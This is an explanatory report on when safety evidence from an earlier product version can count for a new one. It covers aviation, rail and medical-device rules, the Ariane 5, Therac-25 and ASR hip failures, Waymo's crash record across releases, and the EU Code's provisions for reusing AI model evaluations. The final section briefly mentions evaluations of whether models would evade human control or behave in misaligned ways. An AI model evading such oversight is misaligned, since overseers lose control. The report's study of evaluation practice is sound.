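ISO 26262 has a lower confidence requirement of 70%. At its strictest level, the component must have fewer than one potentially dangerous incident per billion hours, and demonstrating this takes about 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A million cars driven 400 hours a year would accumulate those hours in three years.

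DO-178C sets no such figure. An authority considers how long the software has been in service, how often it failed, how well its users reported problems, and what has changed. The standard also warns against assigning software a failure rate based on how carefully it was developed. Daniels and Tudor explain that DO-178C treats the results of the available methods for predicting software reliability as untrustworthy.

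The 510(k) process does not require a good service record, whereas someone who claims that a component is proven in use must produce its history. Under 510(k), a company compares its device with a predicate, which may itself have reached the market through a comparison with a still older device.

The changed product rule also works differently, since it determines which safety standards apply, not a failure rate. Its most useful feature here is that the FAA must consider a change together with relevant earlier ones, so a manufacturer cannot avoid a "significant" finding simply by dividing a large redesign into small steps. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

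French railway law applies a broader test. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the old one. The word "globally" matters because a component can stay the same while the system around it becomes more dangerous.

### Converting a record to new conditions

If the conditions of use are known to differ, an assessor can try to correct the old failure rate with a *K factor* instead of discarding it. A US military standard from 1963 gave one factor for each broad environment: 1 for ships, 6.5 for crewed aircraft and 80 for missiles. Boeing wanted finer distinctions and began collecting data for them in 1973.

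Rise defines the factor as

K = typical failure rate in the new environment / typical failure rate in the old one.

The typical rate is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n rates. Boeing chose it partly because a few very high rates distort it less than they distort an ordinary average. It also gives consistent answers whether an analyst works with failure rates or times between failures.

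The table shows Boeing's preliminary factors relative to military transport aircraft, with confidence limits in brackets.

| New aircraft type | Mechanical and hydraulic equipment | Electromechanical equipment | Electronic equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber | 3.2 (1.1–8.1) | 1.0 (0.5–2.0) | 1.5 (1.1–2.7) |
| Fighter | 2.0 (0.8–4.6) | 1.5 (0.7–3.0) | 2.1 (1.3–3.2) |
| Helicopter | 0.8 (0.3–1.8) | 2.9 (1.4–5.9) | 0.9 (0.5–1.4) |
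| Commercial transport | 0.6 (0.2–1.8) | 0.4 (0.1–1.6) | 0.1 (0.1–0.2) |

Using one factor for a whole aircraft would be misleading, as the helicopter row shows. Moving equipment from a transport to a helicopter nearly tripled the failure rate of electromechanical units but made little difference to the others.

Rise tested the method on the AN/ARC-109 radio, which had 4.838 failures per 1,000 flight hours on the C-5A military transport. Multiplying that rate by 2.1 predicts 10.16 on a fighter. The actual rate on the F-111A was 12.68, which is within the range of 6.3 to 15.5 given by the limits for the factor.

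This was not a fully independent test. Rise repeated the calculation with a factor based only on radios and got nearly the same prediction, but the F-111A's 12.68 was one of the eight fighter rates used to calculate that factor. Without that rate, the prediction is 10.7, so the method still works well in this case.

It is less dependable for an individual product than for an average. The eight fighter rates ranged from 6.3 to 25.8 failures per 1,000 hours. In Rise's fitted distribution for a separate set of 87 aircraft gyroscope rates, the middle 90% runs from about 0.13 to 5.7, a more than 40-fold range. Rates for one kind of equipment can therefore differ by much more than the correction for its environment.

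An assessor can combine a K factor with the borrowing weight from the power prior. If a device had 10 failures in a million hours on transports, a factor of 2.1 makes that record equivalent to 10 failures in about 476,000 hours on fighters. The factor is uncertain, and treating its limits of 1.3 and 3.2 as a 90% range gives a σ of about 0.27 in the earlier formula and a weight of 0.57. The old million hours then count as about 270,000 hours on fighters. This weight accounts only for uncertainty in the average factor, so the spread between individual products would reduce it further.

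A K factor also assumes that the new environment only changes how often the old failures occur. It cannot predict a failure that never occurred in the old environment, because multiplying a failure rate of zero by any factor gives zero.

### Ariane 5 and the flight path

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement, had practically the same design as the one on Ariane 4. The inquiry's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the failure to software carried over from the older rocket.

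The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a signed 16-bit integer. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large for 16 bits. The computer treated this as a fault and shut down. The backup unit had the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The rocket's main computer then used a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

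In terms of the model above, the difficult situation was a horizontal velocity beyond the software's limit. Ariane 4 never exceeded that limit, but Ariane 5 would exceed it on every normal flight. More Ariane 4 flights therefore could not have revealed the fault.

Ariane 5 did not need the calculation that failed. It helped align the system before lift-off, and on Ariane 4 it continued for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but its engineers kept the feature so that the two systems would have the same software. Lions presumes they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well. If so, the software's good record was their reason for not making a change that would have saved the rocket.

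The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80% and because they believed that those values either had physical limits or were well within the software's range. That belief was correct for the velocity variable on Ariane 4. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked it against flight-path data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification.

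The engineers later ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with a software model in place of the real inertial system. They had originally planned to include the real system but decided against it in 1992, partly because they regarded it as already qualified. Lions concluded that feeding simulated Ariane 5 signals into the real unit on the ground would have revealed the failure.

The backup could not help because it protected only against random hardware faults. If each of two units has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given flight, both fail on average once in a million flights. But if the units share a software fault, the second fails whenever that fault makes the first fail.

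Lions recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, then check each against the restrictions on the equipment's use. This is a more useful test of similarity than a code comparison, which would have shown an almost perfect match in this case.

### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Hospitals installed 11, and between June 1985 and January 1987 there were six known massive overdoses, some fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, traced the machine's software to two predecessors, the Therac-6 and Therac-20.

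The older machines were based on models that hospitals had used without computers. Their makers added computers for convenience and kept the hardware *interlocks*, devices that physically stop the machine when it is in an unsafe state. On the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for safety and decided to leave out some of the hardware protections.

In March 1986, an operator at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, then corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. Parts of the machine were then set for different treatments. The patient should have received 180 rads, but according to Leveson and Turner, later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later, and a second patient there died after a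 similar error in April.

The Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, found it after hearing about the accidents. Fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 sometimes tripped three times a week when new students were learning to use it, and he linked this to unusual ways of editing the treatment settings. The machine's independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

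The difference was in b, the chance that a protection blocks the error. The Therac-20's injury record was good evidence about its software and interlocks together, but weak evidence about the software alone. A record of its blown fuses would have been more informative, but nobody had recognised that software errors were causing them. An assessor who wants to borrow the record of a protected system should therefore ask how often its protections had to act.

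Judging whether two designs are similar enough requires knowing where their parts came from. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know until after the accidents that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20.

AECL relied on earlier experience in its 1983 safety analysis. The analysis left out remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing, including field use, had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure.

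The company also overestimated an improvement. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it modified the machines and claimed that the changes had reduced the hazard rate by at least five orders of magnitude. One of the modified machines injured a patient in Yakima, Washington, that December. A physicist there later wrote that the claimed improvement was one reason the staff had not suspected an overdose.

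The shared fault explains only the two Tyler accidents. A different software error caused the second Yakima overdose in 1987, and investigators could not determine which errors, if any, caused the other three accidents. Restoring the interlocks would have guarded against software errors not yet found, which is why Leveson and Turner write that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". In a later article, *The Therac-25*, Leveson adds that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. An assessor who counts such a backup as protection also has to check that the software fault it is meant to guard against cannot disable it.

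The FDA required only a premarket notification for the Therac-25, in which the manufacturer had to show that the machine was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market.

### The ASR hip and a long chain of predicates

DePuy's ASR XL was an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved against a metal cup. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) report in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* that the FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. They traced its predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 different hip-socket components and 15 different femoral heads and sleeves.

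In September 2008 the Australian joint registry reported that the ASR XL had a high rate of revision, meaning surgery to repair or replace the implant. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that surgeons had revised about 13% of ASR XL implants within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

Small differences can add up over such a chain. If each new device has a revision rate only 15% higher than its predicate's, the rate quadruples after ten steps. With a starting rate of 3%, a trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase from one step. It would need only about 110 in each group to distinguish the final device, at 13%, from the original. A regulator is much more likely to notice the decline by comparing each new device with a fixed standard than with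 its immediate predecessor.

The no-worse claim weakens in the same way. An assessor who is 95% confident at each of ten steps is guaranteed only 50% confidence that the last device is no worse than the first, because in the worst case the ten 5% doubts add up. After 20 steps, the guaranteed confidence is zero.

These calculations show how a chain can fail, but they do not prove that the ASR XL declined gradually. Its 95 ancestors formed a family tree rather than a series of successive steps, and a company could cite parts of several devices. Familiar parts may behave in a new way when combined. Some ancestors may also have been poor to begin with. Ardaugh and colleagues point out that many predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that some were no longer in use because they had performed badly.

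A company could cite a device that its maker had voluntarily recalled, as long as the FDA had not formally removed it from the market and no court had found it adulterated or misbranded. An equivalence test has little value if the predicate is a bad device. Rita Redberg, one of the article's authors, criticised the use of recalled devices as predicates in an account by UCSF (2013).

Metal-on-metal hips were in the FDA's highest risk class, and Congress had intended such devices to go through *premarket approval*, which requires clinical data. The 510(k) route was supposed to be temporary for these devices, but in December 2012 it was still open to 19 types of high-risk device. The FDA required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016.

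The agency also began follow-up late. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) reports that in May 2011, after DePuy's worldwide recall, the agency ordered manufacturers to study how the implants were performing. Early ETOPS approvals, by contrast, required problem reporting from the start. An airline can also ground an aircraft, whereas removing a hip implant takes another operation.

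### How often borrowing works

These three cases are well known because they went badly. Other cases of reuse get little attention, such as the Therac-20's use of Therac-6 routines, which hurt nobody because the interlocks remained. Assessing reuse fairly requires the number of approvals that relied on borrowed evidence as well as the number of failures.

In 2011 Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen published a count of 113 medical device recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most serious. Eighty of the devices had come through 510(k) and 21 through premarket approval. The count is weaker evidence against 510(k) than it may seem, because the FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year that way. Eighty recalls in five years is about one for every 190 clearances.

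Only dozens of new devices receive premarket approval each year, so their recall rate may well be higher than that of 510(k) devices. These devices are also riskier, and neither rate shows how the same device would have fared under the other process. The low recall rate for 510(k) devices does suggest that borrowing evidence usually avoids the worst outcomes. It is less reassuring for a device like the ASR XL, whose failures took years to appear and might have gone unnoticed without national registries.

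Refusing all credit can also prevent a frequently updated product from ever qualifying. Daniels and Tudor argue that any software change should restart the count of failure-free hours unless someone can justify keeping the old data. If 1,000 units ran continuously and the count restarted with an update every three months, each version would accumulate about 2.2 million hours, less than the 3 million required for even the lowest IEC 61508 level. No version would qualify, although the product as a whole would gain almost 9 million hours a year.

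Such a strict rule could also discourage manufacturers from fixing known faults, because each correction would erase the service record. Leveson and Turner think that rewriting software to get a clean, simple design may often be safer than reusing it, but a rewritten program has no service record.

An assessor can give credit separately for each part of the design or its operating conditions that matches the earlier case, and ask for new evidence about the rest. For Ariane 5, the Ariane 4 flights were reasonable evidence that the inertial system's hardware could survive a launch. The new flight path needed its own test, which the engineers could have run on the ground.

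## Driverless cars across software releases and vehicle generations

Driverless cars have the best-measured exposure of any AI system, because their operators log every mile and US regulators require them to report even minor crashes. Waymo has the longest published record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. That total spans many software releases and more than one vehicle generation.

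Waymo compares its crashes with a benchmark for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than the benchmark, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about 58 of these serious crashes over the same distance, and the published percentages imply that Waymo's cars had three.

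In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles. The table shows the reductions Waymo reported from that paper alongside the latest ones.

| Type of injury crash | Reduction at 56.7 million miles | Reduction at 271.3 million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At intersections, between vehicles | 96% | 96% | 404 | 15 |
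| With pedestrians | 92% | 93% | 93 | 7 |
| With cyclists | 82% | 86% | 65 | 9 |
| With motorcyclists | 82% | 82% | 43 | 8 |

The weakest result is for front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo's cars had 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. These counts include every crash, whoever was at fault.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison in four cities. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. It also found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). The mileage figures still come from Waymo, since no national rule requires companies to publish them.

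### One record for every version

Waymo publishes separate results for each city. The reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human benchmark is much higher in San Francisco. Waymo does not publish separate results for each software release or vehicle generation.

Waymo explains that dividing the miles into smaller groups would reduce the analysis's statistical power, and that researchers who study automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers' systems. That is a fair precedent for pooling the miles to ask whether a technology has reduced crashes so far. Whether the next release will be as safe is a separate question, which Waymo leaves to a review before each release.

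The pressure to pool miles across software releases and vehicle generations is greatest for fatal crashes. A car must drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 474 million with one, to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is below one per 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate for US drivers. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a separate result on fatalities.

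Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, according to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026). At that pace, they would take about 17 months to drive 300 million miles. If Waymo released new software every six weeks (an invented figure), there would be about a dozen releases in that time, each with only about 24 million miles of its own.

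Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, made a similar calculation in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. He estimated that the company might need 20 years without a fatality to show that its cars were no worse than the average US driver. The service has since grown about tenfold, so the wait is now far shorter. But Koopman also objected that the calculation assumes software updates never introduce a defect, which he said is unrealistic, and a larger fleet does not resolve that objection.

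### What carries over to the sixth generation

Waymo calls its driving system, including the software, sensors and computers, the Waymo Driver. The sixth generation debuted in the Ojai, a minivan-like vehicle built by the Chinese company Zeekr, whereas most of the older fleet are Jaguar I-Paces. The Ojai has 13 cameras instead of the I-Pace's 29, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026), and its cameras, lidar and radar are new designs.

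The company nevertheless presents the two generations as one continuous system. Waymo (2026) called the sixth generation the product of nearly 200 million driverless miles. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) described its technology as an evolution of the "safety-proven Waymo Driver".

In an earlier announcement, Waymo (2024) said more specifically that experience from the whole fleet, including previous hardware generations, drastically reduces the miles needed to train and validate the models that drive its cars. Simulations suggested that the new generation would be ready to operate without a human driver in about half the time. Training on the old miles may well improve the new system's driving, but someone still has to validate that improvement.

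The old record does not cover all of the new generation's intended use. Waymo designed the new generation partly for snow, but the cities in the published comparison have no appreciable snowfall. Miles driven there provide no evidence about driving in snow, whatever borrowing weight they are given.

### What Waymo tests again

Waymo says that before it introduces a new vehicle platform, a new area or a safety-relevant software update, it repeats the kind of analysis it first used to judge the system ready (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy*, 2025). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo staff, gives the details. It sets out twelve criteria for approving a release, covering matters such as collision risk, traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians.

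Waymo predicts a release's collision rate by combining real collisions with simulated ones. Engineers can take a near miss from an earlier drive and simulate how it might have ended. They then compare the new release's predicted performance with that of earlier releases and trace any change to the engineering work behind it. This method resembles Boeing's use of earlier failures on the 777 and has the same weakness, because past events contain few examples of faults unique to the new release. Waymo partly addresses this by tracking how often it discovers new types of situation that could cause severe injuries.

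The review also borrows directly from the driving record, combining tests of the exact configuration with data from previously approved configurations that "remain behaviorally relevant and in scope". Favaro and colleagues say that reliance on each source can vary with the size of the change, but they give no weighting formula or numerical targets. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the fifth generation's record Waymo counted for the sixth. A new sensor suite or base vehicle can also lead to extra reviews. In July 2026, Waymo was testing the sixth-generation system on the Hyundai IONIQ 5 with a specialist on board, although the same system was already carrying passengers in the Ojai.

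Waymo introduces an approved release gradually, caps the fleet's mileage and decides how to divide those miles among cities. This reduces the harm a bad release can do, but early on, crashes alone would reveal only a very bad one. A release that ran on 5% of the fleet for a week would cover about 200,000 miles. Even if it caused ten times the usual number of injury crashes, it would have a 26% chance of causing none in that distance. Waymo therefore depends on more frequent signals, such as near misses and unexpected stops.

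Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, similarly updates its safety case, the documented argument that its service is safe enough, before any safety-relevant software release, hardware change or revision of its operations. According to CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), it must then confirm that the combined risk from driving behaviour, the vehicle and operations still meets its targets.

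### What the rules require after an update

UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, is built around a safety case. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that it encourages companies to use operating experience as evidence, but add that a software update, a retrained model or new hardware makes the relevance of past experience uncertain.

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) write in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that international regulation requires a safety argument before authorities approve an automated vehicle. They say companies should keep monitoring and revising this argument after deployment. Under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, manufacturers must also assess whether an update affects any approved system.

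The United States doesn't apply the UN regulation. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly after a problem appears, often through a recall. None of these rules specifies how many of an old version's miles may count for a new one. By contrast, the FAA requires a significant portion of the service experience for a new aircraft to come from that aircraft itself.

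### Should miles on older software count?

The best argument for pooling is that the results have stayed steady. About 79% of the miles in the current record came after the 2025 paper, yet the reductions by crash type have hardly changed. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) put the record at just over 220 million miles at the end of March. The published reductions imply about 155 injury crashes by then and 183 by the end of June, or roughly 0.70 per million miles through March and 0.55 in the latest quarter. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign that recent updates have made the cars worse.

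The definition of a reportable injury crash also stays much the same from release to release, which removes one common reason to distrust an old record. This consistency does not help with comparisons between companies, because their reporting methods differ.

A long good record can hide a bad release. Suppose the next release has three serious-injury crashes in its 24 million miles, as many as Waymo's cars have had in their whole history. Its rate would be 11 times the previous average, but the rate pooled across all releases would still be about 90% below the human benchmark. A smaller deterioration might not show up at all. A release with twice the usual rate of serious crashes would still have a 59% chance of none in 24 million miles.

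Recalls in 2026 showed that one software fault can affect a whole fleet. In April, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that all of them had the fault.

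Neither recall proves Koopman's point, because the reports do not show whether an update introduced the fault or it was already there. The first recall supports some borrowing of evidence between generations, since a fault in both suggests that they behave alike in that situation. But the favourable crash record could not have clearly revealed either problem, because it excludes freeways and covers only five areas, none of which includes San Antonio, where the flooded road that led to the first recall was located.

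The vehicle itself can also fail. In May 2025 a front wheel came off a Waymo car in Austin, slightly injuring the passenger. Understanding AI reviewed 45 serious crashes and judged this one arguably the clearest case of Waymo being at fault. Miles driven in a Jaguar provide little evidence about whether an Ojai's wheels will stay on, however similar the software is.

### Counting only the newest generation's miles

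Waymo had about 100 Ojais when it announced public rides in May 2026, and about 300 in its commercial fleet by August, according to ABC Color's *Waymo estrena en EE.UU. sus nuevos robotaxis Ojai* (2026). Waymo has not published the Ojais' mileage. A fleet of about 3,800 vehicles driving 4 million miles a week averages roughly 1,000 miles per vehicle per week. If 100 Ojais had driven at that rate for 13 weeks, they would have covered 1.3 million miles by the end of June.

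The table assumes that figure and also assumes that none of the three serious-injury crashes involved an Ojai. It uses the power prior to discount the older crashes and miles, with an initial prior in which every crash rate is equally plausible. The human benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles.

| Share of older miles counted | Total miles counted | 95% upper bound on serious-injury crashes per million miles | Compared with the human benchmark |
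|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 271.3 million | 0.029 | About one-seventh |
| 10% | 28.3 million | 0.13 | About three-fifths |
| 1% | 4.0 million | 0.76 | 3.6 times |
| None | 1.3 million | 2.3 | 11 times |

Even if the new generation had a perfect record, its own miles would be too few to show that it is safer than human drivers. This conclusion does not depend much on the assumed mileage. At 3 million miles, the bound would be 1.0, still almost five times the benchmark.

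An assessor who counted only about 5% of the older miles could conclude with 95% confidence that the Ojai has fewer serious crashes than human drivers. To claim that it is as safe as the older fleet appears to be, the assessor would have to count a much larger share. Without borrowing, the Ojais would have to drive about 105 million miles without a serious crash to reach the bound in the top row. Three hundred of them would take nearly seven years to drive that far, and Waymo would have changed the software again by then.

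The Ojais could match the human benchmark much sooner, with about 14 million clean miles, or just under a year of driving for 300 vehicles. Less serious crashes would provide an earlier check. In 1.3 million miles, human drivers would average about five injury crashes, and Waymo's fleet would average about one. One injury crash or none over that distance would be fairly good evidence that the Ojai is safer than human drivers, but it could not show whether the Ojai is twice as dangerous as the Jaguar. Detecting a difference that large with nine-in-ten probability would take about 20 million miles. If Waymo published mileage by generation, outside researchers could make these comparisons without guessing how far the Ojais have driven.

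## How AI developers and regulators reuse an earlier model's safety evidence

Language models have no published record comparable to Waymo's crash statistics, so developers judge a new model mostly by testing it before release. The most serious tests check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it would evade human control. These tests can take weeks and often need outside experts. Developers may release a new version only a month or two after the last one, so they often rely partly on an earlier model's results.

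The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets detailed conditions for reusing an earlier model's safety evidence. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter requires them to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

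### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

Under the Code, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" by comparing it with a *safe reference model*. The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a model may qualify for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. The reference must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, or the developer has fully assessed it, found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
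2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
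3. No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there is no other reason to expect one.

A new flagship model will rarely qualify, because it usually scores higher than its predecessor. The provision is more useful for a smaller, cheaper model that a developer releases alongside a stronger one. A derivative aircraft engine, by contrast, often produces more thrust than its parent.

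The benchmark condition also depends heavily on the margin of error. Suppose a developer compares two equally capable models on ten independent benchmarks. The new model has about an even chance of scoring higher on each, so the chance that it never does is about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose each benchmark has 500 questions, both models answer about 60% correctly, and the developer ignores differences of up to five percentage points. An equally capable model would pass all ten comparisons about 58% of the time, and one that was three points better on every benchmark would pass about 5% of the time. With only one benchmark, the better model would pass 74% of the time. Samwald and colleagues require a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error, but do not specify the number of benchmarks or the size of the margin.

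The third condition covers differences that benchmarks may miss, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, but only if those differences are "known". A developer can know that training has changed without knowing how the change will affect the model's behaviour, much as Ariane 5's engineers knew about the new flight path but not its effect on the software.

A reference model from before July 2025 can qualify without having had the full assessment. The 510(k) process for medical devices has the same weakness, which affected the clearance of the ASR hip implant. The benchmark condition limits the risk, since a new model can rely on an older model's evidence only if the new model is no more capable.

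### The duties that fall away

If a model qualifies, the developer no longer has to:

- have independent outside experts evaluate the model for that risk
- give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, so that they can monitor that risk after release
- update its report to the AI Office every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified
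- publish a summary of that report.

A developer that uses the exemption must still identify the risks, run its own evaluations, report serious incidents and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies. The exemption therefore mainly reduces outside scrutiny. This is awkward because the developer itself judges whether its model is similar to the earlier one, and outside evaluators would be well placed to find a mistake in that judgement.

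The AI Office can challenge the judgement, but perhaps only after release, because the developer normally has until the model goes on the market to submit its report and can sometimes deliver the full version up to 15 business days later. By contrast, an applicant for ETOPS credit has to persuade the FAA before receiving approval.

The Code (Samwald et al.) does not state directly whether a model that used the exemption can become the reference for another. It requires a reference from after July 2025 to have completed the full assessment, and elsewhere it describes an exempt model as having skipped or reduced parts of that assessment. Barring exempt models as references would prevent a long chain of comparisons like the one behind the ASR hip. Allowing them could let small permitted gains add up from one model to the next.

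If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or carry out everything it had skipped. A developer could replace a model before the missing tests were due. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, is dated 9 June, and the company published the card for their successors 12 weeks later. The six months do not apply if the developer finds that the model's own risks are unacceptable. It must then fix, restrict or withdraw the model.

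### Changes that require a new assessment

Developers also change models that are already on the market. The Code lets them keep the parts of a model's earlier assessment that are still appropriate, but they must update the report if its main safety argument has been materially undermined. For example, further training, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer, or a serious incident involving a similar model can undermine the argument. If the cause is a change the developer made deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

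The rule on similar models requires developers to borrow some evidence. They may choose whether to claim credit for a good reference model, but they cannot ignore a related model's serious failure. Appendix K treats problems with similar aircraft equipment in much the same way.

California's SB 53 has a simpler trigger. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (Mayer Brown, 2025; law quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to qualify. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes largely the same approach and comes into effect in January 2027.

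Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA review planned changes to a medical device in advance, by authorising a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. For example, the maker of software that detects tumours might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests and pass marks for each, and the risks. The manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

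This avoids a problem with the other triggers, because the manufacturer sets the pass marks before it knows how the new version will perform. The law also limits drift by requiring any company that later uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one updated under the plan. The method suits products with a narrow purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model could not list in advance everything that further training might change.

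| Instrument | Trigger | Consequence | Who judges the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The argument that the risks are acceptable has been materially undermined | New assessment and updated report | The developer, which must justify its decision to the AI Office |
| SB 53 and, largely, the RAISE Act | A new or substantially modified model | Published transparency report | The developer, under its own published criteria |
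| FDA change control plan | A significant change outside the plan | New application | The FDA and the manufacturer, partly in advance |

### What developers have reused

Developers describe their tests of a model in a *system card* or *model card*, which they publish with the model. The table lists cases from 2025 and 2026 in which a developer relied on another model's results in a card or launch announcement.

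| New model | Evidence reused | New evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro's tests for severe risks | Content-safety tests | Flash is less capable than Pro |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash's tests for severe risks | Content-safety tests and a comparison of relevant capabilities | No meaningful new capabilities in those areas |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5's assessment and its "High" rating for biological and chemical risk | Standard safety tests, and cyber and self-improvement tests on near-final versions | An update with largely the same safeguards |
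| GPT-5.5 Pro | Most of GPT-5.5's safety results | Separate tests where the extra computing could matter | Same underlying model |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5's tests for misaligned behaviour | None for this claim | Same underlying model |

Reusing safety results is easiest to defend when they come from a stronger model, because a weaker model probably cannot do anything dangerous that the stronger one cannot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on results from Gemini 3 Pro, which had not reached any *critical capability level*. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* defines this as a level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Inferring from a stronger model works less well for behaviour, because a weaker model can still be more willing to comply with a harmful request.

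Developers also reuse evidence between products that run on the same underlying model with different settings. In its *GPT-5.5* card, OpenAI calls that model's results "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro. Pro is the stronger configuration because it uses more computing power on each question, so OpenAI tested it separately where it judged that this could materially affect the risk. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ mainly in their safeguards. In their launch announcement, Anthropic reported testing Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour and concluded that Fable 5 would behave similarly.

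The case for reusing an earlier model's safety evidence is weaker when the new model improves on the old one. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes the model as better than Gemini 3.7 Flash at software engineering, but says its abilities have not materially increased in the areas covered by the company's safety framework. One of those areas is cybersecurity, which relies on many of the same skills as software engineering. Outsiders cannot check the comparison because the card gives no scores for it.

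According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the older model had also reached the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though not the critical levels. A small improvement in a newer model matters more when the older model is already close to a critical level. Google DeepMind could reasonably reuse the results for a domain in which Gemini 3.7 Flash was well below its alert threshold, and ask for new tests on cyberattacks and on these weapons.

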